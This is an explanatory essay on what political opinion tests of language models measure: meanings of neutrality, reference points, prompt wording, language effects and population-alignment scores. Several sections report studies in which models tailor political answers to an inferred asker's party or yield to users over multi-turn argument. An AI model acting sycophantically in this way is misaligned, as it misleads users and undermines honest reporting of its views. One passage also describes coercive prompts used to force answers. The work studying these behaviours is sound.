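# What opinion-skew measurements can and cannot show about AI neutrality

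## Three meanings of a neutral AI, and what opinion tests measure

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on how Americans perceive slant in these systems, reports a survey estimate that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. Researchers have responded by giving the models opinion tests, and the leading models score left of centre on most published tests. A White House order of July 2025 requires government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI.

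Nobody has settled what a neutral model would look like. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common short definition, that a neutral system does not favour some political viewpoints over others. To measure neutrality, a tester has to decide what counts as favouring a viewpoint, and testers have decided this in quite different ways. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its own test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

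### How an opinion test works

Most of the left-of-centre findings come from one basic design. The tester takes a fixed questionnaire, usually one written for people, and gives the model each question with the permitted answers. A model's word choice is partly random, so its answers can vary between runs. A careful tester therefore asks each question many times and records how often each answer comes up. The tester then codes the answers as numbers, for instance from -2 for the most left-wing option to +2 for the most right-wing. A model's *opinion profile* is the full set of answers it gives to a set of contested questions under stated test conditions.

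A profile leans only relative to a *reference point*, which is whatever the test treats as zero. The *opinion skew* is the profile's distance and direction from that point, and it is the figure that appears in headlines.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran three such tests on the same six models. On the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements that they scored from -2 (left) to +2 (right), the models' scores ranged from -1.23 to -0.42. On 25 items from the Pew Political Typology, scored from -1 to +1, they ranged from -0.70 to -0.18. Zero is the midpoint of the scale on both tests.

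Their third test has no midpoint and instead compares each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. It uses 1,540 questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey panel. For each question, the researchers computed the Wasserstein distance between the model's spread of answers and each party's. This distance measures how much of one spread would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the other. All six models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of the questions, and on 75 to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

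Agreement across three instruments is decent evidence that the lean isn't an artifact of one questionnaire. But the instruments define zero differently. A scale's midpoint depends on which statements its writers included, while equal distance from two parties depends on where American Democrats and Republicans stand this year. Neither definition comes with an argument that a neutral model would score zero. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the whole literature, including tests that use the public's own answers as zero. A model that scored exactly zero on the Political Compass would either be centrist or have left-wing and right-wing answers that cancelled out. Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views are political positions too.

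### Population match, balanced presentation and abstention

When people call a model neutral, they usually have one of three things in mind.

*Population match* means that the model gives the answers that some population gives. It can match either the population's median answer (the middle one when all the answers are put in order) or the whole distribution of answers. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define matching the distribution to mean that, for any given question, the model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is. They also note that a product with users everywhere has no obvious population to match.

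*Balanced presentation* means that the model sets out competing views fairly without favouring one. Sorensen and colleagues also define a formal version, in which a response must contain every answer inside the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable at a given time. Developers tend to prefer this meaning. Anthropic aims for equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing political views. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, applies a standard drawn from Wikipedia's rules, that significant viewpoints should be presented fairly and proportionally. Equal and proportional treatment conflict when one side is much smaller than the other.

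*Abstention* means the model declines to take a position. It can refuse outright or respond without answering the question. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies with the ages of the children who attend them.

There are other standards, such as approval by people on opposing sides, which Stray and colleagues propose. But these three are enough to show the problem.

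### One question, four models

In an invented example, a city is debating whether to ban cars from its centre, and a survey finds 60% of the public in favour and 40% against. A tester asks four models the same yes/no question many times each. The public's median answer is yes, because the median answer to a yes/no question is the majority's answer.

| Model | Behaviour | Matches the public's distribution? | Matches the median answer? | Balanced presentation? | Abstention? |
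|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says yes in 60% of runs, no in 40% | Yes | Only when it says yes | No | No |
| B | Always says yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| C | Sets out both cases | No answer to compare | No answer to compare | Yes | Yes, on a broad reading |
| D | Declines | No answer to compare | No answer to compare | No | Yes |

Model A looks perfect in aggregate, but each user gets a flat yes or a flat no at random. Model B always agrees with the majority of the public and never with the other 40%. Model C takes no side, which counts as abstention if the term covers any response that leaves the question open, but not if it covers only refusals. Model D also favours neither camp, but it doesn't help users on either side.

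Different testers would grade these models differently. A tester who wants a model to match the public's distribution of opinions would give Model A a perfect score and have no way to score Model C. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five patterns of response that the company counts as bias, including political opinions that the model presents as its own, one-sided coverage where several legitimate views exist, and refusals without a valid reason. By that list, Models A and B would probably fail for giving an opinion and Model D for refusing, so only Model C is likely to pass.

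The format of the test matters too. Many questionnaires are forced-choice, meaning that only the listed answers count. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that such instruments rule out balance. Model C would have to pick yes or no, the tester would score the pick, and the results would leave out what Model C does for its actual users.

Even if the tester decides to measure skew, the same answers from Model A can give different results depending on which reference point counts as zero. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans favour the car ban, and the public contains seven Democrats for every five Republicans, which gives the overall 60%. Model A has no skew relative to the public, but it leans ten points towards yes relative to a midpoint of 50%. If the tester compares it with the parties instead, it is closer to Democrats, at 25 points away from them and 35 from Republicans.

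Whether a model is neutral therefore depends on which meaning of neutrality someone intends, and the sensible choice may change with the request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which drew up editorial standards from interviews with senior experts, concluded that neutrality "does not admit a single scalar definition" and set separate standards for separate kinds of prompt. Its standards call for balance without steering on a "should" question. But if a user explicitly asks for an argument in favour of the car ban, they count writing it as neutral and refusing as a failure. By that rule, Model D's habit is a neutrality failure, even though it looked like the most cautious of the four.

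### Skewed, biased, wrong

Reports of test results often conflate three claims: that a model's answers differ from a reference point, that the model is biased, and that the model should answer differently. Each claim after the first requires an additional premise.

Competent measurement is enough to show that a model's answers differ from the public's. Model B's yes rate is 40 points above the public's, and people can agree on that gap even if they disagree about everything else.

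Calling Model B *biased* requires a standard. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use the word in an old and largely nonjudgmental sense, to mean deviation from a standard, and they stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers, which is a statistical bias relative to the population. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on a moral baseline, which the percentage does not supply. If "biased" means only deviation from a standard, then calling Model B biased relative to the public just restates the measured difference in a more negative word.

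Most readers, however, hear "biased" as an accusation, which needs more support. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, holds that objectionable bias is a systematic departure from an objective norm. By that standard, an opinion test shows objectionable bias only if the departure is a pattern rather than noise and the reference point is something the model ought to match. Test reports usually leave out the second condition. Kelly also allows an innocent sense of the word, as when we call a coin biased, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing any such sense. If Berker is right, nobody can call a model biased and then say they meant it descriptively. That seems to me a good reason to use "skew" for what the tests measure.

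Bias may also require favouring one side. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Bias* describes a basketball referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often. The reviewer would call him incompetent rather than biased, because his errors are systematic but favour neither team. The same could be true of Model B. If it says yes to whatever anyone asks, including whether the city should keep cars in its centre, its 40-point skew reflects a habit of agreeing rather than a view on traffic policy. A tester can check by reversing the wording of the question.

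To conclude that Model B *ought to answer differently*, we must also assume that the departure is bad on balance and that changing the answers is the right remedy. Danks and London consider a healthcare allocation system whose designers might accept a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. They might deliberately train it on data that reflect the population they want, because matching the existing population would preserve an injustice. Even when a change is warranted, the measured skew doesn't determine which change to make. The developer could remove Model B's skew by turning it into Model A, but that would give four users in ten a flat no instead of a flat yes, which few of Model B's critics are likely to be asking for.

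### Contested questions and disputed facts

All of this assumes a *contested question*, one on which informed people disagree because they weigh values differently, not only because they dispute facts. In an example from Stray and colleagues, whether to support carbon taxes is a contested question, while whether climate change is occurring is a question of fact.

All three meanings of neutrality give poor results on questions of fact. If one person in twenty believed that the Earth was flat, a model that matched the population would tell one user in twenty that it was. Balanced presentation produces what journalists call false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence or consensus for one of them. A model that abstains withholds an answer the user could have had.

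Some value questions are about as settled as any question gets, so the line does not run neatly between facts and values. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that in February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. No laboratory could verify the right answer, but hardly anyone thinks the question is open. Under Anthropic's guideline, Claude should represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, which allows for moral questions that are settled.

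Philosophers of education have worked on the same problem for years, because teachers have to decide which issues to present as open. *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026), a study guide to an article by the philosopher Michael Hand, sets out his objection to the simplest test, which treats an issue as controversial whenever people disagree about it. That test "lets in too much", since some people deny that the world is round. Under the epistemic criterion Hand prefers, an issue is open only if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. This criterion rules out treating the shape of the Earth as open, but it requires someone to judge what reason permits. Hand's own test case was the morality of homosexual acts, and people who disagree about that are unlikely to accept each other's judgement of which views are reasonable.

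Definitions from AI research run into the same difficulty. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Meeting either condition is enough in both definitions, so a false belief with a large enough following counts as reasonable whatever the evidence, unless someone excludes it. They allow for such top-down restrictions, which brings back the question of who imposes them.

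Many questions also mix facts and values. People who oppose a carbon tax may care less about emissions, or they may expect the tax to cut emissions very little, and a yes/no answer does not distinguish the two. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes studies in which models that focus on factual accuracy appeared politically biased because the facts on a contested issue favored one side. Some of a measured lean could therefore reflect accuracy. But a developer could also use this reasoning to explain away almost any lean by classifying enough awkward questions as "settled". Outsiders may not agree on which of these has happened because, as Kelly's work on bias suggests, whom we call biased about a topic depends partly on what we already think about it.

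Sorting questions into fact and opinion can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to seven of ten questions, and a reviewer then removes three of those seven after deciding that they were matters of fact, which the model got right. The model's rate of left-wing answers falls from 70% to 57% (four of the remaining seven), even though the model hasn't changed.

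## What a model's score on an opinion test depends on

A tester can change a model's score without changing the model by reclassifying questions, allowing different answers, rewording the questions, switching languages or ending the conversation at a different point. If small changes of this kind change the score a lot, the score depends on the test about as much as on the model.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed twelve papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of the twelve had used prompts that pressed the model to pick one of the test's four answers, and none had shown conclusively that its results would hold if the wording changed. Röttger's team then ran their own variations of the test on ten models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Developers have since replaced these models, so the numbers are out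 of date, but later researchers keep finding the same weaknesses.

### Forced choices and free text

The Political Compass test offers four answers, none of them neutral. When Röttger and colleagues showed models these answers without requiring a choice, GPT-4 never chose one, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose one for 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the responses that the test could not score. The model had argued for both sides in 63 of them and refused to answer in only 6. Many of the responses that a forced choice rules out are therefore balanced ones.

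The researchers then used increasingly forceful prompts. The strongest told the model that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if it didn't choose an answer. GPT-4 still gave few usable answers or none. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to choose but stopped complying once the prompts included threats.

GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B also responded to the 62 statements in free text, for instance in a blog post, with instructions to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements, and neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. If the models' opinions had just been less stable in one format, some answers should have moved in each direction. A tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree in free text, fits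 the result better.

A model's tendency to agree with statements can distort its score if the questionnaire has more statements from one side than the other. Törnberg and Schimmel coded this questionnaire's statements as 36 right-wing, 20 left-wing and 6 neither. They estimate that a model that tended to agree with everything would score about 0.26 points to the right. All six of their models scored left, so a tendency to agree can't explain the left lean on this test.

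### Wording, order and the choice of questions

Changing a verb in the prompt can change a model's score. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map for 2020. Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. The wording changed the size of the skew but not its direction, since every version left the model in the same quadrant, economically left and socially libertarian.

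Later work mostly agrees. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight downloadable models, found that wording, answer format and the method used to elicit an answer could all change the score. The economic score was especially noisy because it rests on only 18 questions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites three separate groups that found similar sensitivity to how questions are asked. For example, "do you agree or disagree" can get a different answer from "do you disagree or agree".

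*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that different prompts had minimal effect when it tested for bias towards named politicians, countries and companies. Questionnaires may be more sensitive to changes in the prompt than other kinds of test. Chance seems to matter less than wording. When Törnberg and Schimmel put the same questions to the same models four times, the models usually picked the same option each time.

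The choice of questions can matter more than their phrasing. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) describes two Swiss tests. One gave 66 models the 75 policy questions from the Smartvote questionnaire, and the other asked nine leading models to vote in 48 real federal referendums. The usual left-of-centre lean did not carry over to the referendums, where the models agreed most with two centrist parties, Die Mitte and the FDP.

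Two of the nine models voted no in 83 to 94% of the referendums, at about the same rate on progressive and conservative proposals. The paper attributes this to an aversion to change. Whatever the cause, a model that nearly always votes no will look close to whichever parties recommend no most often. The result therefore doesn't cleanly refute the left-lean finding, because some of the apparent centrism could come from a tendency to vote no, much as some of the answers on the Political Compass came from a tendency to agree.

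### Who the model takes the asker to be

Survey researchers have studied for decades how people adjust their answers to the person interviewing them. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether language models do something similar. After finding that models leaned left on three tests, they repeated two of the tests and the 500 questions from the third, the American Trends Panel, that most divided Democrats and Republicans. This time they added one sentence about the asker. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". The experiment produced 30,990 responses from six models.

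In a smaller follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| What the prompt says about the asker | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats (range across six models) | How often the models report that the asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

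With the conservative asker, all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions, and five of the six crossed to the right of centre on the Political Compass. On the study's distance measure, the models moved eight times as far towards the conservative asker's party as towards the progressive asker's.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default prompt was never neutral. A bare multiple-choice question looks like academic survey research, and when they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or similar figure. On this reading, the models were already adapting their answers to an asker who would like a left-wing answer, so telling them that the asker is progressive has little further effect. It would also mean that part of what earlier tests recorded as the model's politics was an adjustment to the tester's presumed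 politics.

A ceiling effect makes the eightfold difference weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions can move at most 30 points further in that direction, but at least 70 in the other. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, each cue moved the models between half and two-thirds of the distance available to it. The distance measure has a similar limit, because the models gave one answer per question and one answer can get only so close to a whole party's spread of answers. When the researchers averaged four runs, the shift towards Democrats under the progressive cue was 0.000, so the "eight times" figure comes from dividing by a number close to zero.

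Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80, and they treat this as a sign of accommodation. But if all the models end up in roughly the same place, those that started further left have to move further, and the authors acknowledge that a ceiling would produce this pattern. With six models, a correlation of 0.80 also narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

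Another possibility is that the models were following an instruction. People often assign a chatbot a role with phrases like "As a lawyer, ...", so a model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models named the Democratic answer as the expected one even under the default prompt, which assigns no role. That isn't decisive, since a model that leans towards the Democratic answer might name it as the expected one for the same reason that it picks it. Their think-tank prompts are better evidence against role-following. One described the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, "studying policy attitudes", which is hard to mistake for a role. This prompt and a matching one for a progressive think tank reproduced the lopsided pattern in a weaker form. Some of the change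 in the models' answers is probably adaptation to the asker, and role-following may account for some of the rest.

The models adapt to a conservative asker, but that doesn't show they were adapting to a left-wing one by default. When the models rated the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly the midpoint. The researchers also tried an "ordinary American", a student doing civics homework and a retiree who got the survey in the mail. If the default lean came mostly from tailoring answers to an imagined academic, the retiree should have reduced it a lot. On the 30 most divisive questions, the retiree moved the models away from Democrats by 0.03 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. This was a small exploratory test, and Törnberg and Schimmel leave open how to interpret it.

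The paper acknowledges that the default lean remains on all three instruments, but its experiment rules out a fixed trait that the model carries into every conversation. How much of the lean depends on the model inferring that the asker is an academic is unresolved, and I'd guess it is less than the paper's title suggests.

Lerner and Yvon avoid any effect of who is asking, because their test has no questions. They measured *perplexity*, which is how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, on texts from political parties in 37 languages. In one analysis they ranked five families of parties from 0 to 4 by how predictable their manifestos were, so that equal treatment would give each family a 2. Social democrats scored 3.0 to 3.3 across the models and nationalists 0.4 to 0.8. But conservatives, at 2.4 to 3.1, scored higher than socialists and other left-wing parties, at 1.5 to 2.2. That looks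 more like a preference for mainstream parties than for the left. It may not be a preference at all, since a text can be predictable because its style is common in the training data.

### Writing tasks instead of questions

Most people ask a chatbot to write something rather than answer a questionnaire. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models on such writing requests before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 issues, 97 from three Swedish voter guides and ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks such as policy briefs, speeches and Instagram captions. Each combination had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, which made 24,717 prompts per model. The six models produced 148,302 texts, of which 146,350 were usable.

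Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts by stance, from exclusively in favour to exclusively against. The researchers have not finished checking its classifications against human coders, so the results depend on a single model, which belongs to the same family as one of the six tested.

With the neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues, and Grok did so on 9. Grok wrote mostly one-sided endorsements on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue.

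This last result is odd for a list that includes both raising and lowering taxes. It may be partly because some of the neutral prompts weren't neutral. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so a model that follows the prompt will argue in favour. The researchers warn that agreement with a proposal as written doesn't show whether a model leans left or right. For example, on a scale from -2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though few voters would support both.

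Grok's answers are harder to explain this way. It scored -0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repeal, so it leaned in the conservative direction on both, opposing the first proposal and supporting the second. Grok was also more supportive than the other models of making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against an average of -0.03), and of several proposals for tougher deportation rules and sentences.

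When Bruinsma and colleagues compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, the Social Democrats were numerically closest for all six models. But Grok was almost as close to the right-wing Moderates, and no difference between parties within any model remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result also partly reflects the coding, which scored every party as agreeing or disagreeing, never as neutral. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would therefore be closest to whichever party held the mildest positions.

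The press release, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), puts the finding more simply. "Middle ground" suggests moderate texts, which describes GPT fairly well. But a model can also score in the middle by writing one-sided texts that cancel out, as Model A did in the car-ban example.

The models argued for a proposal in 83 to 93% of cases when prompted to, and against it in 97 to 99% when prompted to do that instead. The default lean therefore hardly matters for anyone who explicitly asks for a persuasive text.

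A Danish project found that even two closely related tasks can give different results. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes how Stephanie Brandl and colleagues first had chatbots answer a voter guide. The chatbots landed at the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative. The researchers then asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers. The chatbots favoured the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance, which span the Danish spectrum from left to right. If they were simply steering voters towards their own position, they would presumably have recommended the Social Democrats too often.

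### Five turns of argument

All of these tests stop after one response. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used five-turn conversations instead. The study tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 claims, ranging from abortion law to the shape of the Earth. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, played a user who supported the claim, opposed it or was undecided. In one set of conversations, the user asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence, and in the other, the user argued without ever asking for it. A third model read each transcript and judged the assistant's final position.

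The researchers call an assistant *sycophantic* on a claim if it ends up agreeing with the claim when talking to a supporter and disagreeing with it when talking to an opponent. The median assistant did this on 50% of the claims when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. The abstract describes a two- to threefold increase, but the increase in these medians is about 1.6-fold. The gap was much larger for some assistants, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 21% to 87%.

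Part of the difference comes from timing. The researchers judged a sample of 300 conversations turn by turn. After the first turn, the assistant sided with a partisan user in 22% of cases when the user asked and 41% when the user argued. By the fifth turn, the figures were 71% and 78%. A test that stops after one answer will therefore measure many assistants while they are still giving disclaimers.

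Nogueira and colleagues present their method as a way to discover the opinions a model actually holds. It does find stable positions on some claims: under direct questioning, nearly all the large assistants kept to the scientific consensus whatever the user said. But if an assistant ends up agreeing with whoever is talking to it, there is no opinion on that claim to discover, and the test has measured how easily the assistant gives way. In the conversations where the user only argued, the assistant may not even have given way. Nobody asked for its view, so the judge had to infer it from concessions, and people concede that an argument is strong without accepting its conclusion.

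Individual verdicts are also fairly noisy. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the verdicts matched 79% of the time. Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, which makes two of the assistants, but neither did well, so the results show no obvious sign of favouritism.

Not every assistant gave way when the user argued. Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on only 8% of the claims, and Kimi K2 on 24%, which was lower than Kimi K2's rate when the user asked. The researchers take this as evidence that sycophancy comes from training choices and that developers could reduce it. Because assistants differ this much, a result for one in a long conversation can't be assumed to hold for the others.

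### Language and country

Translating a question often changes a model's answer, though it shouldn't. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, which covered 14 languages, language was one of the largest outside influences on the score, especially on economic questions. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) gives average scores for the same 62 statements in many languages, with zero as neutral. The average was -2.49 in Portuguese, -1.10 in English, -0.03 in Spanish and +1.18 in Amharic. The uncertainty is large because there are so few statements, and the 95% interval for English runs from -2.07 to -0.04. The intervals for Portuguese and Amharic are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

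Some of the difference might come from the translations. Lerner and Yvon note that researchers often translate questionnaires by machine, and that the errors can reverse a statement's stance. They describe the earlier findings on language as mixed. The effect of language also depends on the model. In the Swiss referendum test, GPT-5.4 voted the same way across the four national languages 98% of the time, while a Mistral model did so only 50% of the time. In the audit of politicians, countries and companies, language changed the size of the bias but not its direction.

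The reference point also changes from country to country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar US test with the same kind of writing tasks, every model came out closer to Democrats than to Republicans. They suggest the Swedish result looks different partly because Swedish politics is further to the left, for instance on taxes and welfare.

### Comparing models tested alike

Röttger and colleagues concluded from their experiments that testers should imitate what users actually do, vary the conditions to see how much the result changes, and make "local" claims about a particular setting instead of "global" ones about a model's values. Later evidence, including evidence from newer models, supports this advice. It also shows that some directional findings are more consistent than "spinning arrow" implies, since the default left lean recurs across quite different American tests.

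A well-made test can establish a model's opinion profile under stated conditions and compare models tested under the same conditions. If the Swedish prompts push models towards agreement, they push all six, so the prompts alone don't explain why Grok stands out. Across the 107 issues, Grok's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, while the averages for the other five were between 0.77 and 0.82.

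Such comparisons have limits because the same condition can affect two models differently. On the Political Compass, GPT-4o scores -1.12 and GPT-5 scores -1.07 under Törnberg and Schimmel's default prompt, so a tester who used only that prompt would report that the two models had the same politics. When a conservative Republican asks, GPT-4o scores -0.50 and GPT-5 scores +0.47, nearly a point apart and on opposite sides of the centre.

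## Neutrality as agreement with the population

Comparing models under the same conditions can show that one is further left than another, but not where either should be. A popular proposal is that a neutral model would agree with the public, and researchers have a standard score for how closely a model does.

### The alignment score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the panel members' answers. Later researchers have continued to use the score, though those nine models are now obsolete.

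It builds on the Wasserstein distance, which Törnberg and Schimmel also used: the share of answers that would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps they would have to move along the scale. For a single question, the distance is largest when the public unanimously picks one end of the scale and the model always picks the other, which makes it equal to the number of options minus one. The score divides the distance by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

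**score = 1 − W / (N − 1)**

Here W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options. A score of 1 means the two distributions of answers are identical, and 0 means they are at opposite extremes. Researchers average the score over all the questions.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because survey answers usually have an order. Suppose the public all answer "a great deal". A model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always picks "not at all". A measure that ignored this order would score the two models as equally wrong.

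The score ignores refusals, which the researchers compared separately. A model that nearly always ranks refusal first still gets a score, based on how it ranks the remaining options. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither", the researchers place it at the average of the other options, so hedging counts as a middle position.

More recently, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used the score to compare models with the populations of different countries. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied it to reward models, which rate a language model's candidate answers during training.

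Researchers also subtract one group's score from another's to measure partisan lean. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), GPT-4.1 scores 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, a gap of 0.047. A version with extra training on left-leaning economic material has a gap of 0.072. Both scores fell in that version, to 0.701 with Democrats and 0.628 with Republicans, so the gap grew because the model moved further from Republicans than from Democrats.

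### Matching the median or the distribution

Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" (1) to "strongly disagree" (4), and the public's answers are 15%, 40%, 25% and 20%. The median answer is option 2. The distance between the model's answers and the public's is the sum of the gaps between their cumulative percentages at each option.

| | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 | Distance | Score |
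|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 15% | 55% | 80% | – | – |
| Always picks option 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.733 |
| Tosses a coin between options 1 and 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.767 |
| Picks any option at random | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.933 |
| Always picks option 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.500 |

The model that always gives the public's median answer scores lower than the coin-tossing model, which gives only extreme answers. Matching the median is therefore a different goal from matching the distribution, and a model that never gives a moderate answer can still score fairly well. Comparing only averages would be worse, because the coin-tossing model's average answer is 2.5, exactly the same as the public's, and a tester would find no skew. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions instead, but the coin-tossing model does well on that comparison too.

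The table also shows that scores are less impressive than they look. No model could score below 0.5 on this question, because the public's answers are so spread out that no model's answers could be very far from them. A model that picks answers at random scores 0.933.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 early language models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. All the models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A. When answers were averaged over different orderings of the options, models without instruction training chose each option almost equally often. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census responses than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

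A model whose answers are close to random will seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern on Pew's opinion questions. Santurkar's team had reported that models without feedback training came closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. Those groups also had the most evenly spread answers. The same explanation might apply to Elle's finding that reward models matched people on low incomes unusually well. The language models in these tests are several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones. Still, anyone reporting a high score should also report what random answers would have scored.

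A model can also have the opposite problem and give a group's typical answer almost every time. In the results from Santurkar and colleagues, the small early model ada scored 0.798 for agreement with liberals, while text-davinci-003, a later model with feedback training, scored 0.721. Yet of the two, only text-davinci-003 sounded liberal, and its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its low score reflects too little variety rather than conservative politics, because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and real liberals disagree with each other more than that.

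In a Swiss referendum, a model can match the median voter without matching the distribution of votes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9% of 48 votes and Grok in 60.4%, though GPT-5.4 may partly have been recalling results from its training data, according to the paper. In the closest vote, which ended 50.4% to 49.6%, a model that always chose the winning side would match the median perfectly but score only 0.504 against the distribution.

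How a tester collects the answers also matters. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, gave GPT-4o mini 84 policy questions from a large 2022 survey of Americans. For each of 20 demographic groups, they asked the model either to answer 20 times as a member of the group or to estimate the group's percentages in a single response. The repeated answers varied much less than real people's, and the direct estimates were closer to the survey in 77% of cases.

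A model can therefore estimate reasonably well how opinion divides and still give nearly everyone the same answer. If a tester scores those estimates, the result measures how well the model estimates public opinion, not the model's own opinion profile. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise warn against treating option probabilities, repeated answers and self-reported percentages as interchangeable.

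### A platform nobody holds

Both kinds of population match treat each question separately, which can produce a set of opinions that no one holds. For example, a public could consist of three equal groups, each of which accepts two of three proposals.

| | Cut taxes | Keep spending | Balance the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
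| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each group's position is consistent, because Group 1 would borrow, Group 2 would cut spending and Group 3 would leave taxes alone. But a model that gives the median answer to every question supports all three proposals. Unless the government has or expects a surplus, it can't carry out all three together, and no group thinks it should. Philosophers and social choice theorists call this kind of problem the discursive dilemma.

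Matching the distribution doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model answers yes to each of the three proposals two-thirds of the time, independently of its other answers. Its alignment score is a perfect 1, but only 44% of runs produce a combination of answers that some group holds, and in 30% of runs the model answers yes to all three.

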